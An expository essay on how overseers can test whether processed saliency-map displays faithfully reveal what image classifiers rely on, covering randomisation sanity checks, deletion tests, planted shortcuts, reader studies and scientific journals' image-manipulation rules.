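| Absolute values | 8 : 16 | 8 : 14 | 0 : 10 | 8 : 8 | 8 : 8 | 8 : 6 |

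The claim holds in 11 of the 18 displays. That count means little by itself, because adding more clipped versions would raise it. All seven failures come from displays without clipping, so the overseer knows that the claim depends on clipping and can check the raw totals. The weaker claim that the marker contributed something visible holds in 15 displays.

Changing one setting at a time would miss effects that depend on a combination of settings. A tester who started from a clipped display and raised only the threshold would never see the marker disappear, because that happens only when the threshold is high and the map is unclipped.

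Sweeps of this kind seem rare in published work. *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* includes a small one, which recomputes its maps for 36 pairs at four grid sizes between 8 × 8 and 32 × 32. The maps normally use a 16 × 16 grid.

### Removing what the display highlights, and what it hides

If a display correctly highlights the parts of the input that matter, removing them should change the model's output a lot. Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) used two standard versions of this test in *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, deletion and insertion, which Muzellec and colleagues also used to test smoothed maps. Here, deletion replaced pixels with black in order of attribution, and insertion added them in that order to a blurred copy of the image. Both tests measured the class probability.

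To test the processing as well as the attribution method, the tester can run the deletion test twice, once in the order given by the raw map and once in the order given by the display. If the display's order works much worse, the processing has damaged the ranking.

An overseer should also test the regions the display leaves dark by removing them. Suppose the model in the eight-cell example adds up its evidence, so removing a cell subtracts exactly that cell's score from the output. The display that hides scores below 5 shows only cell 5. Blacking out everything else lowers the output from 16 to 10, but blacking out only the marker lowers it to 8. The combined test understates the problem because it also removes cell 7, which counted against pneumonia. The overseer should therefore test each hidden region separately.

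The result also depends on what replaces the missing pixels. One response is a test called remove-and-retrain, which *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) describes. Researchers delete the most highlighted pixels from all the training images and train new classifiers on what is left. If the new classifiers do much worse, the deleted pixels held important information.

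Retraining is the wrong test for auditing the original network. If both the marker and the lung predict pneumonia, a network retrained without markers can learn to use the lung and do nearly as well. The small drop in performance would not show how heavily the original network relied on the marker.

The tester should also choose the removal test in advance, because different tests can rank maps differently. In Kares and colleagues' comparison, Guided Backpropagation did best on deletion (0.069, against 0.127 for Grad-CAM, where lower is better), but Grad-CAM did best on insertion (0.901 against 0.850, where higher is better).

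### Running the same pipeline on a randomised network

A network with random weights has learned nothing about pneumonia. If the same attribution method and processing still produce a convincing picture of lung disease from it, a convincing picture from the trained network is not evidence of what that network has learned.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) compares this to a famous 2009 brain-imaging experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found parts of the salmon's brain that predicted the photographs' emotional content.

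A 2018 dispute among Google researchers made the test well known for saliency maps. In *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reported that explanations from networks with random weights resembled those from trained networks, both visually and on similarity scores. They suspected that a network's lowest layers dominate its explanations, and that the architecture largely determines what those layers represent, even without training.

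Sundararajan and Taly replied that this result came mostly from two choices in the analysis. Adebayo and colleagues had taken absolute values before comparing maps and had included pixels that Integrated Gradients must set to zero. About 80% of the pixels in a typical handwritten-digit image are black, and with a black baseline these pixels get no attribution from any network. Sundararajan and Taly repeated the comparison on 50 digits, randomising the network layer by layer from the output down.

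| How they compared the maps | Rank correlation after randomisation |
|---|---|
| Absolute values, all pixels | close to 1.0 |
| Absolute values, only pixels that are not black | about 0.4 |
| Signs kept, all pixels | 0.0 |

The image itself explains the remaining 0.4. With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients multiplies each average gradient by the pixel's brightness, so both maps contain the same image as a factor even if the gradients are random. When Sundararajan and Taly multiplied different sets of random numbers by the same digit image, the resulting maps had an average correlation of 0.424.

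When the display kept the signs of the attributions, the pictures also changed. Parts of a figure 8 flipped from positive to negative as randomisation removed the network's training. The trained network's attributions followed whole strokes, while the randomised networks' attributions looked disjointed. Sundararajan and Taly examined one method on one kind of image, and they claimed only that the evidence against this method was flawed, not that attribution methods are trustworthy.

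### What the 2018 sanity checks found

A few months later, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* replaced the earlier paper and answered the criticism by reporting results with and without signs. It covers a large photograph classifier, which the researchers randomised in 17 stages, and smaller networks for digits and clothing.

| Attribution method | Effect of randomising the network |
|---|---|
| Gradient, Grad-CAM | The maps changed |
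| Guided Backpropagation, Guided Grad-CAM | The maps stayed almost the same |
| Integrated Gradients, gradient × input | Signed ranks changed almost at once, but a bird in the photograph stayed visible in the unsigned picture |

Guided Backpropagation modifies the gradient by discarding negative values on the way back through the network, which makes the pictures look cleaner. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the Guided Backpropagation result by a Grad-CAM map.

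In a second experiment, the researchers shuffled the training labels and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Such a network can't have learned what a 0 looks like, because its labels had no relation to the images. Guided Backpropagation still gave positive attribution to most of the digit.

The paper compares the failed methods to edge detectors, which outline the objects in a picture without using any model. A bird's outline looks like a sensible explanation for the label "bird", so a viewer who expects the network to use the bird will accept it.

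By this point, the two sides largely agreed that the signed map from Integrated Gradients depends on the weights and that the unsigned picture hardly seems to. They still disagreed about how the display affects viewers, which neither paper tested. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* argues in a footnote that the information lost in scaling, such as the sum of the attributions, would not affect how people perceive the pictures. Sundararajan and Taly thought careful displays could preserve more of the information, but acknowledged that nobody yet knew how viewers interpret the difference.

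For an overseer, the dispute is a clear case of post-processing turning a good raw map into a bad display. If randomising the network changes the marker's scores from 3, 3 and 2 to −3, 2 and −3, a signed display changes dramatically but an unsigned one barely changes. The tester should therefore run the randomisation test on both the raw map and the finished display, with every setting fixed for the latter.

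Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, confirmed that multiplying by the input carries the image's structure into the saliency map regardless of the model's parameters. They also found that conclusions from images don't transfer directly to text, so testing a method on photographs is a poor substitute for testing it on the kind of data the overseer works with.

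### Why failing the test can be misleading

Later critics accepted that an explanation should depend on the model. They questioned whether a similar map after randomisation proves that it doesn't.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, blame the choice of task. In an image of a single digit on a black background, the digit is the only thing to highlight, so a correct map of a trained network may well resemble the map of a random one. They built tasks in which the two maps should differ. In one, each image contained a digit and sometimes an added shape, and they trained one network to identify the digit and another to identify the shape. In another, they placed two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, side by side, and only one determined the label.

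On these tasks, Guided Backpropagation highlighted the object that mattered, and its maps, like the plain gradient's, clearly differed from those of a random network. Yona and Greenfeld present example maps rather than a large measured comparison, but a few clear examples are enough to refute the claim that Guided Backpropagation never depends on the model. Those examples don't make the method safe for ordinary photographs, where its maps for trained and random networks do look alike.

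Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found a more awkward problem, which is that pure noise does extremely well. Many researchers measure similarity with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two pictures patch by patch. One factor in its formula is

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB}+C_2}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C_2}$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance between the patches, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C_2$ is a small constant. Two patches of unrelated noise have a covariance of about zero, so the factor is tiny and the test records a large change. Ranking methods by how much their maps change therefore rewards noisy ones, and raw gradients are noisy.

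Binder and colleagues also explain why a faithful map should sometimes stay similar after a network is randomised. The test usually randomises the network from the output downwards, so the lower layers stay intact at first. If those layers don't respond to the smooth surface of a lake, the layers above them can't either, and the lake should be blank in the maps from before and after randomisation. Many networks also have skip connections that carry signals around a layer. When Binder and colleagues randomised single layers of such a network, its class scores before and after were clearly correlated, so the model had changed less than people using the test assume.

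In their occlusion test, the ranking reversed, and Guided Backpropagation, which had done badly under randomisation, was better than the gradient or Integrated Gradients at identifying regions that affected the output. Binder and colleagues conclude that randomisation shouldn't be the only reason to choose or reject a method. Sarpong and Commey point out that a method can also pass the randomisation test and still be uninformative.

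### How researchers use the test now

Papers from 2026 still include the randomisation test, and their results range from reassuring to alarming. *What Pixels Are Enough?* reports a reassuring result. The complete pipeline ran on 100 photographs with trained and fully randomised networks, and the regions selected with the two kinds of network overlapped by only 0.042 on a scale from 0 to 1. The pixel-by-pixel correlation was 0.278, so some of the image's structure remained after randomisation.

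*Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) reports that after the last three layers of a network were randomised, maps from a method called SplitLRP had a rank correlation of about 1.00 with the originals. The rest of the network was intact, so Binder and colleagues' objection applies, but a method whose maps barely change when the final layers are randomised is a poor choice for checking what those layers learned.

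Many results fall in between. In the driving study, the rank correlation for a steering network fell to 0.44 partway through the randomisation and ended at 0.56. The maps for two other outputs became almost constant, and the correlation was undefined. *Playing the network backward* (2026), which avoids SSIM because of Binder and colleagues' findings, assigns a similarity of 0 when a map is constant over the image. This convention gives a constant map the same score as one that has completely changed, so a tester needs to look at the maps before trusting a low score.

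Comparing the trained network with several random ones gives a clearer answer than a single similarity score. The tester picks a quantity $T$ that the display is supposed to show, such as the lung's share of the visible attribution, and computes it for the trained network and for $B$ randomised ones. The p-value is

$$p = \frac{1+\text{number of random networks with a value of at least } T}{B+1}$$

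Suppose the lung has 60% of the visible attribution in the trained network's display, and 5 of 20 random networks reach that share. Then $p = 6/21$, or about 0.29, and the lung's brightness is no evidence that the network learned to use the lung. If none of the 20 reaches 60%, $p = 1/21$, just under 0.05. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that 20 random draws are enough for a test at the conventional 5% level.

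### Convincing features in random language models

The same problem affects feature displays for language models. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. A language model then wrote labels for 100 features per autoencoder, and the researchers tested whether each label predicted which words activated its feature.

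For the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. The labels carried some information, because a control that gave each word fresh random noise every time scored near chance. Random weights treat the same word the same way each time, so a feature that responds to one particular word can appear without training, and its label will be accurate.

In the trained model, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect of abstract concepts, while in the random models they still responded to only one or a few. A display would reveal this difference if it listed how many different words activate each feature, but not if it gave only the label's score.

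In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used a trained language model but held some of the weights of the explanation tool, a sparse autoencoder, at or near their random starting values. This prevented the autoencoder from properly learning its features. The labels for the partly random autoencoder's features scored 0.87, against 0.90 for a fully trained one. On a test of editing the language model's knowledge through the autoencoder's features, the partly random version scored 0.73 and the fully trained one 0.72.

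In artificial data with 3,200 known features, three of the four autoencoder designs explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features. Most of those they recovered were among the most frequent. An auditor looking for a rare behaviour would need the rarer features, which these tools mostly missed.

These results show that a tidy label and a high score are weak evidence, so the developer should also publish the scores for a randomised version. The results don't show that features from trained models are illusory.

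### Planting a shortcut

None of the tests so far show whether a display would reveal a fault in the model. The tester can check this by building a model with a known fault. In the X-ray example, the tester would add a printed marker to most of the pneumonia images in a training set, train one network on that set, and then train a second network on images without the marker.

Before using the display, the tester has to confirm that the first network uses the marker, by removing it from test images and measuring how far the score drops. The tester then runs the display software on both networks with its settings fixed. If the display doesn't highlight the marker for the network that depends on it, it would have missed a real shortcut. If it highlights the marker for both networks, it would wrongly flag sound models.

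The tester should plant at least one compact shortcut and one diffuse one, because clipping makes diffuse shortcuts easier to see, while thresholding does the same for compact ones. The tester should plant each at several strengths and report the weakest that the display reveals.

The planted fault should also resemble the one the overseer is worried about. *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviews 68 user studies of saliency maps, about a quarter of which deliberately manipulated the model or the data. In one of these, the maps helped people judge models with spurious correlations more realistically, but didn't help when the training labels were wrong or the weights had been reset to random values. In those cases people tended to ignore the maps and go by the predicted labels, so a display that exposes planted markers may be useless against other faults.

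### Asking readers to decide

A display that passes these tests can still mislead people, and asking readers whether they like or trust it won't show whether it does. The reader test should have them make the same kind of decision they would make in practice. Readers see displays from models with and without a planted shortcut, and decide whether to approve each model or send it back.

Two rates describe the outcome. The hit rate $H$ is the share of faulty models that readers send back, and the false-alarm rate $F$ is the share of sound models that they send back. Either is easy to improve alone, since a reader who rejects everything has a perfect hit rate. Sensitivity, written $d'$, combines them to measure how well readers tell the two groups apart:

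$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

The function $z$ converts a rate into a position on the standard normal curve, so $z(50\%) = 0$ and $z(84\%)$ is about 1. Readers who guess have equal rates and a $d'$ of 0.

Suppose a hospital tests two displays of the same raw maps, one plain and one that hides all scores below half the maximum. Separate groups of readers make 80 decisions with each display, half of them about faulty models. These numbers are invented:

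| | Plain display | Cleaner display |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty models sent back | 30 of 40 | 16 of 40 |
| Sound models sent back | 10 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hit rate | 75% | 40% |
| False-alarm rate | 25% | 10% |
| Sensitivity $d'$ | 1.35 | 1.03 |
| Average confidence | 62% | 81% |

Readers are more confident with the cleaner display and raise fewer false alarms, but they miss 24 faulty models instead of 10. In a satisfaction survey, they would probably still prefer the cleaner display.

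The cleaner display could also score better on overall accuracy. In the test, it lowers accuracy from 75% to 65%. But if only one model in 20 were faulty, as might happen in practice, the same rates would give 75% accuracy with the plain display and 87.5% with the cleaner one. Because most models would be sound, readers who approved nearly all of them would appear to judge well.

With the plain display's $d'$ of 1.35, readers who sent back only 10% of sound models would catch about 53% of the faulty ones. So about 22 of the 35 points lost in the hit rate come from greater reluctance to reject a model, and about 13 come from poorer discrimination. Training or a different instruction might fix the reluctance, but only a better display can restore the information that the threshold removed.

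This split would be uncertain in a real study of this size. The drop in the hit rate is more than three times its standard error, but the difference in $d'$, 0.32, is smaller than its standard error of about 0.45. The hospital would need roughly eight times as many decisions for that difference to reach two standard errors, and even more if the same few readers made them all.

### What reader studies have found

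Tests of whether saliency maps mislead readers have given mixed results, which depend more on the task than on the map. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) planted a cue by training networks on photographs with written captions. Some networks relied more on the caption and others more on the picture, and the researchers knew approximately which. Fifty people looked at saliency maps and judged which of the two had mattered more. They were right 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. An overseer checking whether a network relies on a hospital's printed marker faces a similar task.

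Müller's review offers more encouraging evidence that saliency maps help people find faults in a model. Of the 47 studies that compared saliency maps with no map, 55% reported a benefit in at least one condition, 30% a harm, and 70% no effect. The percentages overlap because one study can report several outcomes. Benefits were most consistent when people had to find a bug or a bias in the model, and rare when they had to classify the image themselves.

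The benefit was often incomplete, however. According to Müller's description of *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), people who saw saliency maps were less likely to recommend a biased model for sale but did not fully reject it. Interviews with professional developers suggested another risk, because some stopped looking for problems after finding an apparent one in a few examples.

Nguyen and colleagues (2021) tested whether people could tell if a model's label for an image was right. Saliency maps did not help with everyday objects, and AI experts gained no more from them than laypeople did. The maps made people less accurate on difficult images that had been altered to fool the model. Müller, who cites the study, suggests that people who didn't know the objects found the maps convincing and accepted wrong labels.

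Several studies that deliberately degraded their maps found little effect. In one, people estimated the age of faces about as accurately with distorted maps as with normal ones. In another study, sensible-looking maps were more harmful, because people agreed with the model whether it was right or wrong. However, one study found that maps viewers had rated poorly did lower performance.

Distortion may still be harmful. As in the CUE study, a worse display can do little damage if even a good one doesn't help, and estimating a person's age doesn't require knowing what a model looked at.

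Kares and colleagues compared how people felt about explanation maps with what they could do with them. They analysed results from 166 technology graduates, who each used one of three kinds of map to estimate a classifier's accuracy on various classes and to predict which images it would get right. One kind came from LIME, which changes parts of the image and highlights the sections that affect the output.

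| | Grad-CAM | Guided Backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in estimated accuracy (points) | 18.1 | 20.3 | 21.3 |
| Wrong predictions about single images | 37% | 39% | 40% |
| Best on how many of seven automatic measures | 2 | 4 | 1 |

Grad-CAM led to significantly better estimates than either alternative, but trust and satisfaction did not differ significantly between the groups. Guided Backpropagation, which failed the 2018 sanity checks, did best on the automatic measures. A developer relying on those measures would therefore have picked a map that helped people less, and a questionnaire would not have revealed the difference. The differences in performance were small, though, and the study compared attribution methods, so it can't show what happens when only the processing changes.

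### Does a better chart help?

In *Evaluating the utility of feature importance visualizations in SHAP*, Collaris, Liang and colleagues (2026) kept the scores fixed and changed only the chart. Across two experiments, 546 people answered questions about why a model had predicted a particular house price. They saw SHAP values as ordinary bars, as a waterfall plot in which each bar starts where the last one ended, or as a force plot that puts all the contributions on a single line. The waterfall and force plots are meant to show that the contributions add up to the prediction.

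People understood the waterfall plot no better than the bars, even on questions about adding up contributions. They did worse with the force plot, mainly when it was the first chart they saw. A reader test should therefore either give each person one display or balance the order in which people see the displays.

The researchers then redesigned the elaborate charts, reversing the colours and changing the reading direction to match common practice, but this made no notable difference. In the combined data, people who knew more about AI found the charts more informative but answered slightly fewer questions correctly. Approval from an expert panel is therefore a doubtful substitute for testing whether readers understand a chart.

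People who found a chart more informative did tend to answer more questions correctly, so preference is a noisy guide to performance but still has some use. Readers could find the answers to these questions on the chart, though, whereas an auditor has to notice a problem that nobody has mentioned.

### Clinicians and auditors

There is little evidence from professionals. Only six of the 68 studies in Müller's review tested experts in the subject of the images, and four tested AI experts. Adding a saliency map to medical images usually did not make clinicians more accurate.

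In the closest test of display choices, radiologists diagnosed bone fractures. The more experienced radiologists were more accurate with finely detailed maps than with coarse ones. The less experienced were more accurate with ordinary heatmap colours than with a red and blue scheme that indicated whether a fracture was present. Neither effect appeared in the other group, so a display tuned to one group might not suit the other.

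These radiologists judged patients, not the model. The ophthalmologists who compared processed displays stated their preferences, and most participants in Zhao and colleagues' study and the CUE experiment were laypeople or students judging photographs. None of these studies tested how changing only the post-processing affects a clinician's or auditor's judgment of whether a model is safe to use. Müller's search ended in February 2024, so a newer study may exist.

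Researchers could run such an experiment with existing tools. They could train networks with and without a planted hospital marker, compute one set of raw maps, process those maps in two ways, and ask radiologists or auditors which networks they would approve.

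## What scientific journals require of processed images

Scientific journals have dealt with a similar problem for more than twenty years. Readers of a biology paper see a picture that somebody has cropped, brightened and perhaps coloured, while the original file stays in the laboratory. Journals have written rules about which changes authors may make, which they must disclose and what they must keep. Some journals also check the pictures, and these checks provide some evidence of how often authors break the rules.

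### The Journal of Cell Biology's rules

The best-known rules come from the *Journal of Cell Biology*. According to the science writer Rachel Tompa, the journal switched to electronic submission in 2002, and one of the first papers contained unusable PowerPoint images. While reformatting them, the managing editor, Mike Rossner, found that they had been altered. The journal then began checking the images in every paper it accepted. Rossner and Kenneth Yamada explained the journal's rules in a 2004 article, which has since become a landmark, according to *Restrictions on Image Manipulation* (2019), a training guide from AMED, Japan's medical research agency.

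The rules have four parts:

- Authors may not enhance, obscure, move, remove or introduce any specific feature in an image.
- They may adjust brightness, contrast or colour balance, but only across the whole image and only if this hides or deletes nothing in the original.
- They must disclose nonlinear adjustments in the figure legend.
- They must mark the joins between pieces that come from different images or different parts of one image.

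Rossner and Yamada add that authors should keep the original data exactly as they acquired it.

The difference between linear and nonlinear adjustments is easy to write down. If $s$ is a pixel's original brightness on a scale from 0 to 1 and $d$ is its displayed brightness, a linear adjustment and a gamma adjustment, the most common nonlinear one, are

$$d = \alpha s + \beta \qquad\text{and}\qquad d = s^{\gamma}$$

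A linear adjustment keeps equal differences in brightness equal. A gamma adjustment keeps the pixels in the same order of brightness but stretches some differences and squeezes others. With $\gamma = 0.5$, for example, a pixel value of 0.3 becomes 0.55, while a value of 1 stays at 1.

Anyone who knows $\alpha$, $\beta$ or $\gamma$ can undo either adjustment, unless the result leaves the range that a screen can show. Values below 0 all become black and values above 1 all become white, so the differences among those pixels are lost. The second rule has a condition attached because even a linear adjustment can destroy information in this way.

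### Why Rossner and Yamada rejected particular edits

Many of their examples are blots, which show the proteins or DNA fragments in a sample as dark bands. A faint band may mean that the sample contains a small amount of a particular molecule.

In one example, they raise the contrast of a blot in two steps. They accept the first because every band stays visible, and reject the second because several bands vanish. They also warn against removing the grey background completely. A missing background gives a reviewer reason to suspect that faint bands were removed too.

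The eight-cell X-ray shows the same difference. Raising the bottom of the display range to 0.3 erased the whole marker, but raising it to only 0.05 would have left all six positive cells visible.

Rossner and Yamada also forbid using Photoshop's stamp tool to copy a patch of clean background over an unwanted mark, because an apparent stain may be real and biologically important, and another scientist might recognise it. An author may not remove the mark even if they believe it is irrelevant. By the same reasoning, an author could not remove the highlighted notch from the retinal photograph.

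Rossner and Yamada also reject edits that leave the conclusion intact. In one blot, somebody lightened a single band to make a series look more regular. In a micrograph, somebody blackened gold particles by hand to make them easier to see, although the particles were in the original. Rossner and Yamada call both edits misconduct, though they regard inventing a result as worse than making weak data look better. An author who wants readers to notice the particles can add arrows, or colour the particles and disclose the colouring.

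Images that readers will compare need to be processed in the same way. AMED gives the example of a normal protein and a mutant one that seem to occupy the same places in the cell only because somebody has suppressed the weaker signal in the mutant's image.

In the last example, authors may reduce the number of pixels in an image but not increase it. Each pixel in the reduced image is an average of real ones, whereas adding pixels would require the software to invent data that the microscope never recorded.

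### Current publisher policies

Elsevier repeats the 2004 rule on specific features almost word for word in its policy page, *Allegations of image duplication or manipulation*, and credits the *Journal of Cell Biology*. It accepts changes that improve clarity, as long as they don't hide or remove anything in the original.

Springer's *Digital image integrity* requires authors to apply adjustments uniformly across a whole panel, including the controls. For microscope images, the figure legend must disclose any false colour, threshold adjustment or gamma change, and authors must define every colour scale and give its intensity levels. They must also list their software with version numbers and make any custom processing code available. Editors may ask for the unprocessed files and may halt peer review if the authors can't supply them.

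Springer's rule for blots that need high contrast is that authors should supply several exposures in the supplement, so no single setting has to show both the strong bands and the faint ones. This rule would suit attribution displays particularly well.

Scientists do not fully agree on these rules. In 2003 the Microscopy Society of America said that authors generally need not report gamma correction. A committee of the US National Academies later tried to write common guidelines for images and gave up. Its co-chair, Phillip Sharp, said that whenever one member made a detailed proposal, another objected that it wouldn't work in their field. Rules for photographs of gels may therefore need a lot of adapting to suit pictures of a neural network.

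### Severity and intent

The International Association of Scientific, Technical and Medical Publishers (STM) set up a working group to help editors respond consistently to altered images. It published a draft in September 2021 and a final version that December. Pesquisa FAPESP's *War on Photoshop* and Infosecurity Magazine's *Publishers Tackle Doctoring of Research Images* (2021) describe the draft's three levels:

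| Level | What it covers | Example | Response before publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Changes that don't affect the conclusions | Contrast adjusted to highlight a finding | Accept a corrected image |
| 2 | Significant changes that break accepted standards and alter critical features | Repositioned bands in a blot | Notify the authors' institution; accept a correction if they show it was a mistake |
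| 3 | Severe manipulation with clear evidence of intent to mislead | Selective cropping that no longer represents the original data | Reject unless the explanation is excellent; notify the institution |

Rossner objects to the third level in *Comments on STM "Recommendations for handling image integrity issues"*, arguing that intent matters to an institution investigating misconduct but not to an editor deciding whether to publish. He proposes instead that an editor who suspects manipulation ask for the source data, check whether the figure represents it accurately and, if not, ask whether the difference affects the interpretation.

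One journal revokes acceptance when four editors agree that manipulation has called a paper's conclusions into question, and it doesn't investigate intent, according to the Royal Society of Biology's *Focus on: Image Manipulation*. The Council of Science Editors' *Digital Images and Misconduct* also leaves out the legal test of intent, defining fraud as falsifying or fabricating image data.

The disagreement over intent is smaller than it looks. Science Editor's *Recommendations for Handling Image Integrity Issues* (2022) reports a panel discussion that included Sowmya Swaminathan, a member of the STM working group. She says that intent does not ultimately decide the outcome and that the important question is whether the article's claim still stands. STM discontinued the group in March 2026, but Elsevier's page still directs editors to the group's classification, which includes evidence of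 intent among its criteria.

Rossner's approach suits attribution displays better. A library's default settings can hide a hospital marker when nobody meant them to, and an overseer can rarely find out what the designer intended. But the overseer can compare the display with the raw map and ask whether the difference changes the decision.

A similar table from the University of Iowa (2024) places extreme contrast that deletes background data at level two, and unequal processing within one image at level three. By these standards, hiding every score below half the maximum would be a level-two offence, and masking everything outside the lung would be level three. This would be strict for attribution maps, since researchers routinely publish them with both kinds of processing, usually with an explanation and no wish to deceive. The levels therefore don't reliably indicate a designer's guilt,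 but they rank the harm sensibly, because a mask removes the marker even when the marker scores highly.

Rossner also disagrees with letting editors ignore minor problems that leave a paper's main conclusion intact, because a reader may care about that particular piece of data. An overseer auditing a model can easily be such a reader. In the eight-cell example, the main conclusion might be that the model uses the lung, which is true, but the overseer needs to know about the marker.

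### Checklists for microscope images

Even if a journal forbids bad edits, readers may be unable to interpret its figures. *Community-developed checklists for publishing images and image analyses* (Schmied, Nelson and colleagues, 2023) addresses this problem for light microscopy and leaves manipulation to other guides. Its checklists have three levels. "Minimal" items are non-negotiable, "recommended" items are what authors should aim for now, and "ideal" items are for the future.

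Microscopes often record plain intensities and software assigns the colours, so the colour advice applies to attribution maps almost unchanged. A numbered colour bar is good practice for any image and mandatory for one in false colour. It should give absolute values so that readers know the range shown. For colormaps such as jet or viridis, a separate greyscale version with linear scaling may help. Images that readers will compare quantitatively need identical processing.

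Even at the minimal level for analysis software, authors who create a new sequence of processing steps must name each step, give the order and key settings, share the code where possible, and supply example inputs and outputs. If they use machine learning, they must also provide the model and test it on data not used in training. The order of steps matters just as much for attribution displays. In the eight-cell example, the order of two clean-up operations determined whether the strongest lung cell remained.

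In the final version of the paper, Schmied and colleagues add a warning that interpolation can greatly distort small or magnified images with fewer than 100 × 100 pixels, though its effect may be negligible in large ones. They recommend enlarging the original pixels without interpolation. Most displays interpolate Grad-CAM maps, which are far below that limit at 7 × 7 or 14 × 14 cells.

Schmied and colleagues want both the original and the published image to be available. They strongly discourage offering data "upon request" because requests often fail, but they don't ban it, since many laboratories have nowhere to store very large files. An attribution map is usually no bigger than the image it explains, so a developer would have little excuse for not supplying the original map with the display.

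### What screening found

According to AMED's summary of Rossner's account, about a quarter of the papers that the *Journal of Cell Biology* accepted had at least one figure that broke its rules without affecting the interpretation. The editors could ask for a new figure in such cases. In about 1% of accepted papers, the manipulation did affect the interpretation, and the journal revoked its acceptance. AMED takes the first number as a sign that authors often don't know which manipulations are allowed.

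*Figure errors, sloppy science, and fraud* (Williams, Casadevall and Jackson, 2019) reports comparable numbers from the *Journal of Clinical Investigation*. The journal's editors checked 200 papers that were close to acceptance in 2018 and early 2019. They found problems with blots in 21% and with other images in 27.5%. Of the 55 papers with problems in other images, 49 had minor ones, such as undisclosed reuse of the same picture. The journal rejected two papers (1%).

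Peer reviewers had missed the vast majority of these problems. Williams and colleagues say that finding them takes a dedicated person with a keen eye, and their own screening missed errors in two papers that the journal later corrected. If expert reviewers don't notice a duplicated photograph, an overseer is unlikely to notice that a heatmap has lost its low scores, because the missing scores leave no trace in the picture.

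It is less clear whether the rules changed how authors behave. The two sets of figures don't show this, because the journals looked for different things. The *Journal of Clinical Investigation* found mostly duplicated images, while many of the 2004 examples concern retouching. A survey of 20,621 papers published between 1995 and 2014 found inappropriate duplications in 3.8%. Rossner told Chemistry World that this agreed with the numbers he had been publicising for years, which surprised him given how openly his journal had advertised its screening. But he pointed out that most journals did no screening, so most authors had little reason to fear being caught.

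Between 2013 and 2015, a group of physiology journals queried 326 authors about modified images. Of these, 190 later submitted another paper, and only 8 were involved in a second query. The yearly number of queries also fell. This suggests that people learn from having their own figures questioned, but without knowing how often the journals queried other authors, it's hard to say how much of the improvement came from the queries.

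Checking early also saves work. Staff at one molecular biology journal spent about half an hour resolving an image problem before publication and six hours resolving one afterwards.

### Brain maps as a closer comparison

A brain activity map resembles an attribution map much more than a photograph of a gel does, because the whole map is calculated and the person who makes the figure chooses the colours. Software calculates a statistic for each small volume of the brain, hides the values below a threshold, colours the rest and lays them over a scan of the anatomy.

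The field has no standard for those colours. In *Susceptibility of domain experts to color manipulation*, Christen, Brugger and Fabrikant (2021) showed people two scans, one labelled as a healthy brain and the other as a dead one, in one of four colour scales. Participants rated how much they trusted each picture to support its label. Ratings varied more among the 134 brain-imaging experts than among the 134 laypeople. The average deviations, summed over the two pictures, were 4.34 points for experts and 3.00 for laypeople. Christen and colleagues conclude that colour influences experts more. But this measure also includes ordinary disagreement among experts about what a scan can prove, so it is weak evidence about colour. The result is still a reason not to assume that expertise protects readers from being influenced by colour.

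Taylor and colleagues propose fading weak results instead of hiding them. Journals don't require this, and few researchers have adopted it, although many brain-imaging programs now support it. In one of their examples, the usual display shows a single active region on the right side of the brain. The faded version also shows a weaker response in the matching place on the left, so the activity is much more symmetrical than it seemed.

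They also recommend showing values outside the brain, where no real activity can occur. If those values look as strong as the ones inside, the whole map is probably noise. Masking a heatmap to the lung does the opposite. Showing the surroundings is even more important for an attribution map, because a high score outside the anatomy may be real and may be what the audit is meant to find.

Their third recommendation is to use colour for the size of an effect and opacity for the strength of the statistical evidence. An attribution map usually has only one number per cell, with no separate measure of reliability. A developer could estimate reliability by repeating the calculation with different baselines or random samples.

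Some researchers object that they already upload their complete results to a public archive. Taylor and colleagues reply that many readers never look there. A reanalysis of the project in which about 70 teams analysed the same scans showed widespread agreement, but it appeared three years after the original paper and had far less impact.

A figure can mislead readers even when the text corrects it. The only figure in the dead salmon paper showed the spurious brain activity that appeared before the researchers corrected for the number of tests they had run. The text stated that nothing remained after the correction, but many people remembered the picture and drew the wrong lesson. A caption saying "low scores hidden" could fail in the same way, so it is safer to show the map before and after processing, side by side.

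Other researchers object that doctors need definite regions. Taylor and colleagues answer that applying a hard threshold makes part of the decision before the doctor sees anything. A surgeon who needs a yes-or-no map can still make one from the faded version, but can't recover the hidden values from a thresholded picture. The same applies to an overseer who needs a simple answer about a model.

### Which rules carry over to attribution maps

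| Journal rule | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|
| Don't alter one part of the image selectively | Yes |
| Process compared images identically | Yes, but one scale may not suit them all |
| Apply adjustments to the whole image | Yes, but it protects much less |
| Prefer linear adjustments | No |
| Disclose false colour | Not as an exception, because every map has it |
| Don't add pixels | Partly, because an overlay has to be enlarged |
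| Keep the original | Yes, with more to keep |

The first rule forbids masks that blank out everything except the lung. It also seems to forbid semantic redistribution, which moves credit from one cell of the map to another. Researchers can comply by presenting regional totals as a measurement made from the map, like a chart of cell counts made from a micrograph. Schmied and colleagues ask authors who publish such a chart to show an example of the image behind it, and a regional display could likewise include its raw map.

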